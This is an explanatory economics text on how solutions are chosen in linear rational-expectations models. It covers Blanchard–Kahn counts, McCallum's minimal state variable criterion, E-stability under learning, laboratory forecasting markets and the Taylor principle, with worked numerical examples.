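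This changes the meaning of a solver's messages. The rule leaves more than one stable path for [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.8] and excludes every path for [1.1, 0.1; 0.1, 1.2]. The equations have self-consistent solutions in both cases, but the rule fails to select one. Okano similarly attributes the close agreement between different programs, typically to within 10⁻⁸, to their use of the same rule, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the economy would follow the chosen path.

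Okano accepts that the rule is sometimes more than a convention. When households' transversality conditions leave only one path, choosing it requires no additional assumption. The share price of 20 is an example if investors look ahead forever. The rule adds an assumption when it excludes growth that transversality would allow, or explosive inflation when nothing limits money prices. McCallum objected to any selection of solutions by their stability.

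Okano distinguishes two ways to respond when many stable paths remain. An economist can add equations, such as a fiscal rule that makes the price level depend on government debt and future budget surpluses, but that changes the model. Or they can keep the model and add a second selection rule, such as choosing the path with the smallest variance. Okano finds that the smallest-variance rule removes sunspots if the candidate solutions differ only in their sunspots.

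Without that restriction, the minimum-variance rule can select a solution other than the simplest one. In the earlier model with a = 2 and an unpredictable shock x, the simplest solution was y(t) = x(t). But y can also rise by only 0.25 when the shock is 1, provided that people expect −0.375 next period, since 2 × (−0.375) + 1 = 0.25. That expected value then halves every period. This solution has the lowest variance of any stable solution, a quarter of that of y(t) = x(t), so the rule would select it even though it makes today's outcome depend on past shocks that no longer matter for any other reason. Okano does not claim that an economy would settle on the path with the lowest variance. That would depend on how people learn and coordinate, and on which policies they believe.

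## Choosing the solution with the fewest state variables

McCallum's criterion directly excludes variables that matter only because people expect them to. *On Non-Uniqueness in Rational Expectations Models* (McCallum, 1981) introduced a procedure for finding solutions without such variables, and the 1983 journal version supplied the usual definition. A state variable is anything already given that helps determine today's outcomes, such as the capital stock or the weather. The minimal state variable (MSV) solution uses as few state variables as possible.

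### The two parts of the definition

The first part requires the solution to be a linear function of a minimal set of state variables. A set is minimal if removing any variable or group of variables would leave no solution that works for all admissible parameter values. A coin toss cannot belong to a minimal set, because the model can be solved without it. Different sets can carry the same information, in which case they describe the same solution.

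A minimal set can still allow several solutions. If it includes a lagged variable, such as last period's inflation, finding that variable's coefficient usually means solving a quadratic equation, which has two roots. The second part of the definition narrows these to one by requiring the solution to keep using a minimal set in every special case, including when the lagged variable drops out of the model's equations. In that case, last period's inflation could affect today's only because people expected it to, so its coefficient in the solution has to be zero. The MSV solution is the one that meets this requirement.

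### Inflation and money growth

McCallum demonstrates the rule with a more general version of the earlier money-growth example, which uses Phillip Cagan's model of the demand for money:

m(t) − p(t) = γ + α·E[π(t+1)] + ξ(t).

Here m and p are the logarithms of the money supply and the price level, so m − p measures the purchasing power of the money people hold. π is inflation, and ξ is a random influence on money demand whose changes, u, are unpredictable. The coefficient α is negative. With α = −4, one extra percentage point of expected inflation reduces people's real money holdings by about 4%.

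The central bank sets money growth at μ₀ + μ₁π(t−1). A sensible policy would have a negative μ₁, so that money grows more slowly after high inflation. Combining this policy with the change in money demand from one period to the next gives

μ₀ + μ₁π(t−1) = π(t) + α·(E[π(t+1)] − last period's forecast of π(t)) + u(t).

Now guess that π(t) = b₀ + b₁π(t−1) + b₂u(t), use the guess to work out both forecasts, and match the coefficients on π(t−1). The result is μ₁ = (1 − α)b₁ + αb₁². When α is −4, this becomes 4b₁² − 5b₁ + μ₁ = 0, so

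b₁ = [5 ± √(25 − 16μ₁)] / 8.

If μ₁ is zero, the model reduces to the earlier example with constant money growth, and b₁ can be 0 or 1.25. To see why 1.25 is self-consistent, suppose that money growth is zero, inflation is 4%, as people forecast, and they now expect 5%. The one-point increase in expected inflation makes them reduce their real money holdings by 4%, which is what happens when prices rise by 4% and the money supply stays the same. But last period's inflation does not appear in the model when μ₁ is zero, so the MSV solution is b₁ = 0.

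For any other μ₁, the MSV coefficient is the one that goes continuously to 0 as μ₁ goes to 0. Here it is always the one given by the minus sign in the formula. The table compares this choice with the Blanchard–Kahn count.

| μ₁ | Candidates for b₁ | MSV solution | Non-explosive solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1.25 | 0 | One |
| −2 | −0.32 and 1.57 | −0.32 | One |
| 1.2 | 0.32 and 0.93 | 0.32 | Infinitely many |
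| −10 | −1.08 and 2.33 | −1.08 | None |

The two criteria agree in the first two rows. When μ₁ is 1.2, both candidates are stable, as are infinitely many solutions with additional variables, but only b₁ = 0.32 is MSV. If inflation starts one point above normal and no further shocks occur, it returns to normal within a few periods when b₁ is 0.32, but is still almost half a point too high after ten periods when b₁ is 0.93.

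When μ₁ is −10, the central bank overreacts. One point of excess inflation leads to inflation 1.08 points below normal in the next period, then 1.16 points above, and the swings reach about 37 points after 50 periods. The MSV solution explodes in this way whenever μ₁ is below −9. If μ₁ is above 1.5625, no real value of b₁ exists, so the model has no MSV solution.

The μ₁ = 1.2 case has a weakness that is not apparent from b₁. Matching the coefficients on u gives b₂ = −1/(1 − 4b₁). In the MSV solution, an unexpected rise in money demand lowers inflation one for one when μ₁ is zero, and nearly eight for one when μ₁ is 0.9. At μ₁ = 1 the response is infinite. At 1.2 it is positive, so a rise in money demand raises inflation by 3.4 times its size. McCallum (2002), in *Consistent Expectations, Rational Expectations, Multiple-Solution Indeterminacies, and Least-Squares Learnability*, later set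 aside some parameter values as not "well formulated" because they led to implausible discontinuities. A similar standard might exclude μ₁ = 1.2, which would leave this model without a clear case of several stable solutions.

### Why stability is a poor selection rule

McCallum objects that choosing solutions by their stability defeats one of the main purposes of a model, which is to find out whether a proposed policy would stabilise the economy. Economists who discard every unstable solution in advance cannot use the model to learn that a policy leads to instability. In the Cagan model, the MSV solution shows that a moderate reaction to inflation dampens it and that a reaction stronger than −9 produces growing swings.

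A defender of the Blanchard–Kahn conditions could reply that the count does give a warning. For μ₁ = −10, a solver would report that no stable solution exists, and an economist could reasonably conclude that the policy is dangerous. This weakens McCallum's objection, but the solver would still not show what happens under the policy, and a model entered incorrectly could produce the same message.

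McCallum also complains that stability does not single out a fundamental solution in models with many stable solutions. In their textbook, Olivier Blanchard and Stanley Fischer adopt the working assumption that the conditions for such multiplicity are not met in practice. McCallum answers that this assumption is unjustified in various cases.

He also rejects John Taylor's 1977 proposal to choose the solution with the smallest variance. The proposal is ambiguous in models with more than one variable of interest. In the earlier inflation model with a = 2, the rule selected the solution in which inflation varies least, but expected inflation varies least in the simplest solution, where it never changes. An economist therefore has to decide which variable's variance to minimize before applying the rule. Individuals also have no reason to choose the least volatile solution for the whole economy.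 A trader who would prefer less volatile prices still makes money by forecasting the prices that other traders' expectations will produce.

### Tracking the roots

With one lagged variable, finding the MSV solution means choosing between two roots. Larger models need a systematic procedure. McCallum (2004), in *On the Relationship Between Determinate and MSV Solutions in Linear RE Models*, describes one for models of the form

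y(t) = A·E[y(t+1)] + C·y(t−1) + u(t),

where y is a list of variables and A and C are matrices. A solution has the form y(t) = Ωy(t−1) + Γu(t), and substituting it into the model gives AΩ² − Ω + C = 0. With n variables, the model has 2n roots, and each way of assigning n of them to Ω gives a different candidate. Two variables allow up to 6 candidates, and ten variables allow up to 184,756.

We can find the MSV solution by multiplying C by a number s, reducing s gradually from 1 to 0, and following each root as it changes. When s reaches zero, past values no longer enter the model, so Ω should also be zero. Half of the roots will have moved to zero, and the MSV solution uses those roots at their original values, where s = 1.

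In a model with a single variable, this procedure always selects the smaller root, so if exactly one stable solution exists, it is also the MSV solution. McCallum found that the same is not true with several variables.

McCallum's counterexample links two nearly independent equations with coefficients of only 0.01 or 0.02. In the first, the variable has a coefficient of −0.4 on its expected future value and 1.5 on its past value. On its own, this equation would have two unstable roots and no stable solution. The second has corresponding coefficients of −1.5 and 0.2, which on their own would give two stable roots and infinitely many stable solutions. The roots of the linked system change with s as follows.

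| s | Roots close to those of the first variable | Roots close to those of the second variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.56 and 1.06 | −0.83 and 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −3.39 and 0.89 | −0.80 and 0.13 |
| 0.6 | −3.20 and 0.70 | −0.77 and 0.10 |
| 0.2 | −2.77 and 0.27 | −0.70 and 0.04 |
| 0 | −2.50 and 0 | −0.67 and 0 |

At s = 1 there are two unstable roots and two jump variables, so by the Blanchard–Kahn count there is one stable solution, which uses the roots −0.83 and 0.16. The MSV solution instead uses the roots that reach zero as s falls. These start at 1.06 and 0.16, so the MSV solution explodes. An economist who sorted the roots by size would miss this, because the root that starts at 1.06 becomes smaller in absolute value than the one that starts at −0.83 before s falls to 0.6.

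The stable solution in this example is hard to believe as a description of an economy, because the second variable has to move enough for its tiny influence on the first to stop the first from exploding. Solving for Ω shows that if the first variable was one unit above normal last period, the second must fall by about 450 units. Weaker links would require a still larger movement, and with no links the rank condition fails. However, the same equations predict an explosion if people follow the MSV solution instead.

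McCallum considers continuity an advantage of the MSV solution. Its Ω changes gradually with the model's parameters, whereas the group of smallest roots can change abruptly. This advantage is limited in the Cagan model, where b₁ passed smoothly through μ₁ = 1 but the response to shocks became infinite.

### Intrinsic bubbles and the linearity requirement

McCallum says that the MSV solution is unique by construction. Froot and Obstfeld's intrinsic bubble is an apparent counterexample. In the earlier example, the fundamental price 20D and the bubble price 20D + cD² both depend only on the dividend D, so counting state variables cannot distinguish them.

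This kind of bubble is also possible with other numbers. If dividends rose or fell by 10% each period instead of 22.4%, an exponent of about 3.7 would work in place of 2.

In *Intrinsic Bubbles*, Froot and Obstfeld (1991) argue that such bubbles can explain several puzzling features of the American stock market more plausibly than the usual examples of rational bubbles. An intrinsic bubble can keep prices away from their fundamental value for a long time without looking explosive, because it moves with dividends.

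McCallum's linearity requirement excludes 20D + cD² and so preserves uniqueness, but it selects the solution by its linearity rather than by its number of state variables. A trader who knows only the dividend has no obvious reason to regard a linear formula as more fundamental than a curved one. Economic arguments such as the transversality condition give better grounds for excluding this bubble, if investors look ahead forever. McCallum notes that his criterion has no general version for nonlinear models, where linearity could not be the test.

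### Several solutions with the same variables

Even among linear solutions, several often satisfy the first part of the definition. Chatelain and Ralf (2018), in *A finite set of equilibria for the indeterminacy of linear rational expectations*, count the stable solutions in which each jump variable is a fixed linear function of the predetermined variables. If a model has n predetermined variables and s distinct stable roots, where s is greater than n, there are at most s!/(n!(s − n)!) such solutions, which is the number of ways to choose n roots from s. With three predetermined variables and five stable roots, the maximum is ten.

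The earlier capital and share-price model with the matrix [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.8] has one predetermined variable and two stable roots, 0.96 and 0.74. It therefore has infinitely many stable paths, including two on which the share price is a fixed multiple of capital, q = 0.618k and q = −1.618k. If capital is 10 above normal, the share price is either 6.18 above normal or 16.18 below it. Chatelain and Ralf propose replacing the continuum of sunspot solutions with this finite set, but each solution would persist only if people selected the same roots in every period.

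Backus, in *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, argues that McCallum's technique closely resembles the stability conditions and fails whenever they do not give a unique bounded solution. This criticism is fair for the first part of the definition, which leaves both 0.32 and 0.93 in the Cagan model when μ₁ is 1.2. It does not hold once the second part is added, because only the smaller value goes to zero as μ₁ does.

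The second part can still look like an arbitrary tie-breaker. Desgranges and Gauthier (2003), in *Uniqueness of Bubble-Free Solution in Linear Rational Expectations Models*, noted that it seems unrelated to the meaning of a bubble and looked for an independent reason to accept it. They proposed calling a solution bubble-free only if no sunspot solutions exist close to it. They then studied models in which a single variable depends on its expected next value and on L past values. Such a model has L + 1 solutions that use only L lags.

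The case with one lag shows how the test works. Suppose that the roots are 0.5 and 0.8, so that the variable can shrink each period to either 50% or 80% of its previous value. If people expect the variable to be β times its current value next period, the ratio of the current value to the previous one will be

R(β) = 0.4 / (1.3 − β).

This response function crosses the diagonal at 0.5 and 0.8. Near 0.8, raising the expected ratio by 0.01 raises the actual ratio by about 0.016. People can therefore let a random signal move the ratio slightly above or below 0.8 if the signal keeps its current value with a probability of about 81%. The expected departure is then about 62.5% of the current one, and multiplying it by 1.6 gives the current departure. Near 0.5, the same increase raises the actual ratio by only about 0.006. A sunspot there would require people to expect a larger departure next period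 than today's, which a signal that only switches between two values cannot produce.

Desgranges and Gauthier proved that this pattern holds throughout their class of models. Sunspot solutions exist arbitrarily close to every minimal solution except McCallum's, whether or not the economy has a unique stable path. Gauthier similarly showed that in single-variable models with any number of leads and lags, only the solution built from the smallest roots is locally unique. If that solution would require complex coefficients, no solution is locally unique.

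These results justify the second part of McCallum's definition without setting coefficients to zero. But Gauthier's result assumes that people agree on the variable's normal level and are uncertain only about how it returns there. If they can also disagree about the level, no solution is locally unique when the model has many stable paths. Both papers also prove their results for one variable, where the MSV solution always uses the smallest roots. McCallum's two-variable counterexample shows that this need not hold in larger models.

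### Does the answer depend on the method?

Al-Sadoon (2021), in *The Spectral Approach to Linear Rational Expectations Models*, argues that the MSV solution is not well defined until an economist specifies an algorithm. He describes the MSV approach as finding one particular solution and setting to zero the arbitrary component that separates it from the others. Different algorithms can start from different particular solutions and therefore reach different answers.

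The earlier model y(t) = 2E[y(t+1)] + x(t), with an unpredictable x, illustrates his point. One algorithm might return y(t) = x(t). Another might assume that people make no forecast errors, which gives

y(t) = −0.5x(t−1) − 0.25x(t−2) − 0.125x(t−3) − …

This also satisfies the model, although y(t) then depends on every past shock but not on today's. A program using this algorithm would treat y(t) = x(t) as the second solution plus an arbitrary component. Al-Sadoon concludes that estimates of how much sunspots contribute to economic fluctuations partly reflect the choice of algorithm.

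Al-Sadoon's objection applies to programs that set a leftover component to zero and label the result MSV. The example does not refute McCallum's own definition. The model can be solved with x(t) as the only state variable, so the MSV solution is y(t) = x(t), whichever solution a program finds first.

McCallum's procedure can still select different solutions depending on how an economist applies it. In the capital and share-price model with two stable roots, McCallum's 1999 method would shrink the coefficient on capital in the share-price equation. When that coefficient reaches zero, the share price no longer needs to depend on capital. The solution in which it doesn't has a root of 0.9. Restoring the coefficient changes this root to 0.96, so the method selects q = 0.618k, in which share prices rise when capital is plentiful. The 2004 method shrinks every coefficient on past values, including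 the 0.9 that measures how much capital survives each period. The root that then reaches zero started at 0.74, so extending this method to the model selects q = −1.618k, in which share prices fall when capital is plentiful.

The definition refers to coefficients in all the structural equations, which favours the second answer. The first is easier to defend economically, because it depends on whether traders have any reason to consider capital when they price the share. It also does not change the physical durability of capital. Both answers follow from a reasonable reading of the rule, so uniqueness depends on specifying which coefficients go to zero.

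McCallum (2009), in *Causality, Structure, and the Uniqueness of Rational Expectations Equilibria*, links uniqueness to the causal structure of the model. An equation that relates today's x to tomorrow's z could mean that people choose x because of what they expect z to be, or that x directly affects z later. McCallum argues that a model must specify which of these applies before it can be a guide to actual behaviour. By that standard, the equations alone are not enough to identify the fundamental solution.

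Al-Sadoon proposes a different remedy, called regularisation. A modeller specifies a penalty, such as the total variance of all the variables or fluctuations at implausible frequencies, and selects the solution that minimises it. Al-Sadoon proves that, under suitable conditions, this solution is unique and changes continuously with the model's parameters, which standard statistical methods require. Specifying the penalty removes the ambiguity McCallum found in Taylor's rule, but it does not give traders a reason to coordinate on the selected solution.

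### A label and a hypothesis

McCallum uses the criterion to label one solution as bubble-free, so that economists who want to ignore bubbles know which one to study. He also uses it to support a hypothesis that actual markets generally follow that solution. If the hypothesis is true, several problems in the literature have no practical importance, including the sunspots that some economists fear when central banks react strongly to inflation forecasts.

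The label does not establish the hypothesis, and McCallum accepts that rational expectations provide no general reason to rule out bubbles. He tries to make the hypothesis plausible by counting solutions. With constant money growth, b₁ can be 0 or 1.25, and one of these two values is bubble-free. If the solutions are instead counted by the economy's initial inflation rate, the bubble-free solution is one of infinitely many. McCallum considers it unclear which way of counting is relevant to markets. Neither count gives a probability, because the model gives no reason to treat the possibilities as equally likely. For the two-variable model, in which the MSV solution explodes and another solution is stable, McCallum suggests finding out which solution people could learn.

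## Checking whether people who learn would reach the chosen solution

Traders have no reason to pay 20 for a share just because McCallum's criterion or the Blanchard–Kahn conditions select that price. They do not solve the economist's model. If the economy follows the selected solution, people's behaviour must lead it there, and the usual explanation is that they learn from past data.

McCallum (2006), in *E-Stability vis-a-vis Determinacy Results for a Broad Class of Linear Rational Expectations*, argues that a solution is implausible if people could not learn it. The standard learning process assumes that people collect more and more data, that the economy's structure never changes, and that people estimate the right equation with a suitable method. If they cannot learn a solution under these favorable conditions, they are unlikely to learn it in practice. Success is weaker evidence than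 failure, because real forecasters lack these advantages.

People's learning also changes what they are trying to learn, a problem the economist Margaret Bray studied in 1982. As the online textbook QuantEcon explains, people in her model use a forecasting method that would be optimal if their environment stayed the same, but their own learning keeps changing it. They sometimes reach rational expectations anyway.

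### Perceived and actual rules

The test starts with a perceived rule, such as "the share price is always 21". People forecast with this rule and act on their forecasts, and the model gives the actual rule that prices follow as a result. The map T from perceived to actual rules is a response function whose inputs are forecasting rules instead of single forecasts. A fixed point of T is a self-consistent rule, meaning that prices follow it when people use it to forecast.

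With an interest rate of 5% and a share that pays 1, if investors expect a constant price P, the actual price is T(P) = (1 + P)/1.05. If they expect 21, the price is about 20.95. Investors who revise their expectation towards the actual price will therefore lower it, and they stop only at 20.

Let θ stand for the numbers in the perceived rule. A solution is E-stable if the equation

dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ

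brings nearby rules back to it. Here τ is a notional time that measures how far people have revised their beliefs. When θ is a single number, the slope of T at the solution has to be below 1. The slope is 0.952 for the share. A slope of −2 also passes, because people move only part of the way towards the actual rule at each step and so do not overshoot.

*Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria* (Evans and Honkapohja, 1994) explains why this equation describes forecasters who re-estimate their rule by least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. When the number of observations, t, is large, each new forecast error moves their estimate, on average, about 1/t of the way towards the actual rule.

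### A bubble that repels learners

Suppose that investors know only last period's price when they make their forecasts. Let d be the price's deviation from 20, and suppose they believe that d(t) = b·d(t−1). They expect next period's deviation to be b²·d(t−1), so today's deviation is that forecast divided by 1.05:

T(b) = b²/1.05.

This map has two fixed points, b = 0 for the fundamental solution and b = 1.05 for the bubble. The slope of T is 0 at b = 0 and 2 at b = 1.05, so only the fundamental solution is E-stable.

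If investors believe that the deviation grows by 4%, it grows by 3%. If they then expect 3%, it grows by 1%, and after nine full revisions b is below 0.01. Investors who start by expecting 6% see growth of 7%, and then 9% once they expect 7%. Learning moves them away from the bubble solution in this case too, but it does not bring them to the fundamental one, which is possible because E-stability describes only what happens near a solution.

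The bubble is even more fragile if investors can see today's price. A deviation of 1 requires them to expect a deviation of 1.05 next period. If they expect the deviation to grow by only 4%, they will pay just 0.99 above normal. At that price they expect a smaller deviation next period, which lowers what they will pay again, so the market clears only when the deviation is zero.

*Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions* (Evans and McGough, 2018) generalises the example to y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + x(t), where x is a fundamental that fades at rate ρ. The fundamental solution is y(t) = x(t)/(1 − aρ). People can learn it if a is below 1 but not if a is above 1. They can never learn the bubble solution when they observe x.

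John Cochrane objected that people may not observe x, in which case they might learn the bubble solution. He was right about the case where a is positive and people forecast from past values of y alone, using exactly the two lags that the bubble solution requires. The bubble solution is then E-stable. Evans and McGough show that it stops being E-stable when people include a third lag, whereas the fundamental solution stays E-stable with any number of extra lags as long as a is below 1. Since forecasters do not know in advance how many lags they need, it is reasonable to require that a solution stay E-stable when they include extra ones.

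### Determinacy and learnability

Consider a model with one lead and one lag,

y(t) = a·E[y(t+1)] + c·y(t−1) + u(t),

where u is an unpredictable shock. The model has two roots, and each solution without sunspots uses one and leaves the other unused. If people observe current values, such a solution is E-stable when

1/(unused root) < 1 and (used root)/(unused root) < 1.

If exactly one stable solution exists, the root it uses lies between −1 and 1 and the root it doesn't use lies outside that range, so both conditions hold. McCallum proved that determinacy implies E-stability in a class of linear models with any number of variables, leads and lags, if learners observe current values.

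The reverse does not hold. Determinacy depends on the size of the unused roots, but E-stability also depends on their sign. McCallum illustrates this with a model that adds a forecast two periods ahead. The table lists the solutions without sunspots, each labelled by the fraction of y that carries over to the next period.

| Coefficients on next period, two periods ahead and last period | Non-zero roots | Stable solutions | Learnable stable solution |
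|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, −0.2, 0.4 | −6.71, −1.07, 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.279 |
| −1.5, 0.05, 0.4 | 30.64, −0.926, 0.282 | 0.282 and −0.926 | 0.282 |
| 1.5, −0.05, 0.1 | 29.3, 0.557, 0.122 | 0.122 and 0.557 | None |
| 1.5, −0.05, −0.1 | 29.3, 0.773, −0.088 | −0.088 and 0.773 | 0.773 |

In the second row, the 0.282 solution leaves −0.926 unused, and 1/(−0.926) is −1.08, which is below 1. The other solution leaves 0.282 unused, and its inverse is about 3.5, which is above 1. Only the 0.282 solution is learnable, so McCallum concludes that indeterminacy need not matter in practice in such cases. He did not test sunspot solutions and makes no such claim about them.

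The same conditions can be applied to McCallum's two-variable counterexample, in which the MSV solution explodes and a different solution is the only stable one. The roots were −3.56, 1.06, −0.83 and 0.16. The stable solution leaves −3.56 and 1.06 unused, the MSV solution leaves −3.56 and −0.83 unused, and both pass. E-stability guarantees convergence of least-squares learning only for non-explosive solutions, which favours the stable solution. But the test does not reject the MSV solution, so learning does not settle the disagreement between the two criteria as clearly as McCallum might have hoped.

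A determinate solution may not be learnable if people have to forecast before they see current values. In Muth's crop market, p(t) = θ·(price expected last period) + shock. If θ is 2, the model still has a unique stable solution. But if farmers expect a price 1 above normal, the actual price is 2 above normal, and revising their belief towards it takes them further from the solution. McCallum replies that his theorem assumes that learners observe current prices, and that his conditions then hold for every θ. This defends the theorem, but farmers who must plant before the market opens cannot observe the current price.

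### McCallum's theorem and its exceptions

McCallum made a stronger claim for his own criterion in *The Unique Minimum State Variable RE Solution Is E-Stable* (2003), arguing that the MSV solution passes the learning test whenever a linear model is "well formulated". As before, this condition rules out discontinuous responses.

In the model with one lead and one lag, a permanent rise of 1 in fundamentals changes the normal level of y by 1/(1 − a − c). As a + c rises towards 1, this response grows without limit, and just above 1 it becomes a huge fall. If a well-formulated model must have a + c below 1, the theorem is easy to check here. The MSV solution uses the smaller root, so it can fail the test only if the larger root lies between 0 and 1, which requires a + c above 1.

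The same standard would exclude the last two rows of the table, where people cannot learn the MSV solution and the coefficients add up to 1.55 and 1.35. It would also exclude the earlier inflation model with a = 2, where a belief that inflation will be one point above normal makes it two points above. This second exclusion is harder to accept, because a real central bank could follow the weak interest-rate rule that produces this coefficient. Dismissing the model as badly formulated leaves open where people's learning would lead under that policy.

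Evans and Honkapohja found further exceptions in a model where the outcome y depends on its previous value and on forecasts, made one period earlier, of y in the current period and the next two. If people believe that a fraction b of y carries over from each period to the next, the fraction that actually carries over, T(b), is a cubic function of b and can have three fixed points.

With suitable coefficients, this cubic is T(b) = 0.072 + 0.11b + 1.8b² − b³. This is the response function from the founder's startup, so people learn either 0.1 or 0.9, depending on where they start. The MSV solution is 0.1, where shocks almost vanish after one period, while at 0.9 they take about seven periods to halve. Both solutions remain E-stable when people add unnecessary lags to their forecasting rule. The coefficients add up to 0.982, so the example is compatible with McCallum's theorem, which shows that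 people can learn the MSV solution but doesn't rule out their learning another.

Learning can also lead away from the MSV solution. If T(b) = 0.9 + 1.45b − 2.2b² + b³, the fixed points are −0.5, 1.2 and 1.5. Only −0.5, the MSV solution, gives a stable path. But people who start with b = −0.4 find an actual value of about −0.1, and further revisions take them to 0.74, 1.17 and eventually 1.2. They learn a solution that grows by 20% a period, although both of the economist's criteria select the stable one. The coefficients sum to 1.15, so McCallum's standard would again exclude the model. Evans and Honkapohja also show that if the lag coefficient is between −1 and 1 and expectations have a weak enough effect on outcomes, the only stationary solution of this simple form is also the only robustly learnable one.

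### Learning to follow a sunspot

In Evans and Honkapohja's model, people can learn sunspot solutions only if their forecasting rule contains exactly the right variables. If the rule includes extra lags, learning converges from some starting points and diverges from others nearby.

Woodford (1990), in *Learning to Believe in Sunspots*, studied an economy in which each generation works when young and holds money to spend when old, and people learn by making ever smaller corrections. He found that the economy can converge to a stationary sunspot equilibrium even if people do not initially believe that the sunspot makes a significant difference.

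An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the outcome is −2e + e³, where e is the forecast for next period, and a sunspot switches between red and blue, with a 20% chance of keeping its colour each period. People estimate a separate average outcome for each colour. If they believe the average is 0.1 on red days and −0.1 on blue days, their forecast on a red day is −0.06, because tomorrow will probably be blue. The outcome is then about 0.12. They raise their estimate for red days and lower it for blue days, which moves the outcomes further apart, until the averages settle at about 0.96 and −0.96.

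If people ignored the colour, they would learn the fundamental solution, y = 0, because the slope of −2 is below 1. Once they track the colour, any small difference between red and blue days grows by 20% with each full revision. Whether people can learn the fundamental solution therefore depends on which variables they choose to track.

### Laboratory markets

McCallum recognised in 1999 that E-stability is a hypothesis about behaviour, and economists have tested related hypotheses in the laboratory. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, participants forecast a price, a computer calculates the price that results from their forecasts, and the experimenters pay participants for accuracy.

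Heemeijer, Hommes, Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2009), in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*, compared two such markets. Each group had six participants and lasted 50 periods. They knew roughly how the market worked but not its equation, which was

price = 60 ± (20/21)·(average forecast − 60) + a small random shock.

The minus sign gives negative feedback, as in Muth's crop market, and the plus sign gives positive feedback, as in a share market. In both markets, the only self-consistent price is 60, and it is E-stable. Prices soon settled close to 60 under negative feedback. Under positive feedback, participants quickly agreed with one another, but mostly on prices that drifted slowly above and below 60.

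We would expect this difference in speed from least-squares learning. If participants forecast the average of their initial guess and all later prices, one observation would remove about 98% of the initial error under negative feedback. Under positive feedback, about 85% of the error would remain after 50 periods. Real participants also extrapolated trends, which can keep prices moving past 60. In either case, E-stability is little help in predicting where prices will be over any period that matters to traders.

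Larger departures occurred in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments* (2008), in which Hommes, Sonnemans, Tuinstra and van de Velden asked participants to forecast the price of a share with a fundamental value of 60. In most groups the price rose far above that, and in some it approached the experimenters' cap of 1,000. Participants were following trends, so these were not the rational bubbles of the share-price model, in which forecasts are right on average.

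Sunspots have proved harder to induce. Marimon, Spear and Sunder (1993), in *Expectationally Driven Market Volatility*, showed participants a coloured signal that had no effect on the economy. Prices followed the signal only in groups that had first seen it move together with a real shock. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, used a market with a high-price and a low-price equilibrium and publicly announced a high or low forecast at random. Traders consistently coordinated on the announcement when the market collected all bids and set one price, but not always when they could watch one another's offers during trading. For this to happen, traders also had to agree on what the announcement meant, which a plainly worded forecast makes easy.

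Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?*, replaced the human forecasters with language models. With a memory of three past periods and settings that made their answers more varied, the models reproduced the broad difference between positive and negative feedback. They did not strictly follow rational expectations, and their forecasts differed from one another less than people's did.

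## The Taylor principle as a way to leave one stable inflation path

A central bank can change how many stable inflation paths its economy has. In the earlier inflation model, the bank sets its nominal interest rate at φ times inflation, and φ is also the model's only root. Raising φ from below 1 to above 1 reduces the number of stable paths from infinitely many to one. The Taylor principle, named after John Taylor, is the advice to keep φ above 1, so that the interest rate rises by more than one point for each extra point of inflation.

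### How the response changes the root

Suppose that the real interest rate, r, is constant and that the bank's inflation target is zero, so that it sets the nominal rate at r + φπ(t), where π is inflation. Since the nominal rate must also equal r plus expected inflation, the earlier model reduces to

E[π(t+1)] = φ·π(t).

If φ is 1.5 and inflation is one point above target today, people must expect it to be 1.5 points above target next period, 2.25 the period after, and about 58 after ten periods. The only path that does not explode keeps inflation at target. If φ is 0.8, the same one-point deviation shrinks to about 0.1 points after ten periods. Deviations of any other size fade too, so every starting value gives a bounded path, and sunspots can add new deviations at any time.

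In 1975, Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed that inflation is indeterminate if a central bank fixes its interest rate regardless of inflation (φ = 0). The Taylor principle seemed to remove this problem without requiring the bank to control the money supply.

Central bankers usually justify the principle differently. If they raise the nominal rate by more than inflation has risen, the real rate goes up, people spend less, and inflation falls. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, points out that this reasoning belongs to an older kind of model, in which people look only at the past. Suppose that each extra point on the real rate lowers output by 1%, and that each 1% of lost output lowers next period's inflation by 0.1 points. A deviation of inflation then shrinks by 5% a period if φ is 1.5 and grows by 2% a period if φ is 0.8. This older model has only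 one path for any φ, and the principle makes that path stable, whereas in the forward-looking model it makes all paths but one unstable.

The economist Robert King noted that a φ below −1 also leaves one stable path in the forward-looking model, although it would be hard to describe such a policy as stabilising. With φ = −1.5, the bank cuts its rate by 1.5 points for every point of inflation, and every path except zero inflation alternates between inflation and deflation in growing swings.

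### Output and slow-moving prices

In the one-equation model, the bank cannot affect output. The standard New Keynesian model, which Okano uses to show how policy coefficients determine whether the Blanchard–Kahn rule selects a path, adds firms that change their prices only occasionally. It has three equations:

y(t) = E[y(t+1)] − s·(i(t) − E[π(t+1)] − rⁿ(t))

π(t) = β·E[π(t+1)] + κ·y(t)

i(t) = φπ·π(t) + φy·y(t).

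Here y is the gap between output and its normal level, i is the nominal interest rate, and rⁿ is the natural rate, the real rate that would keep output normal. In the first equation, people spend less when the real rate is above the natural rate. In the second, where β is close to 1, firms raise prices when demand is strong or when they expect inflation. The third equation is the bank's rule, where φπ and φy measure how strongly it responds to inflation and output.

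Output and inflation can both jump, so a unique stable path requires two unstable roots. If neither response is negative, the condition is

κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − β)φy > 0.

With β = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and φy = 0.5, this requires φπ to be above 0.95. The threshold is slightly below 1 because the bank also responds to output. If inflation were permanently one point higher, output would be 0.1% higher by the second equation. At the threshold, the bank would raise its rate by 0.95 points in response to inflation and 0.05 in response to output, or one point in total. The condition therefore requires the bank to respond more than one for one to a permanent rise in inflation. The table gives the roots when s is 1.

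| φπ | φy | Roots | Stable paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 and 1.11 | One |
| 0.96 | 0.5 | 1.61 and 1.002 | One |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.63 and 0.98 | Infinitely many |
| 0 | 0 | 1.38 and 0.73 | Infinitely many |

Larger models have more complicated conditions for determinacy. Cochrane warns that determinacy is a property of the whole system, so economists cannot establish it just by checking that one policy coefficient exceeds 1.

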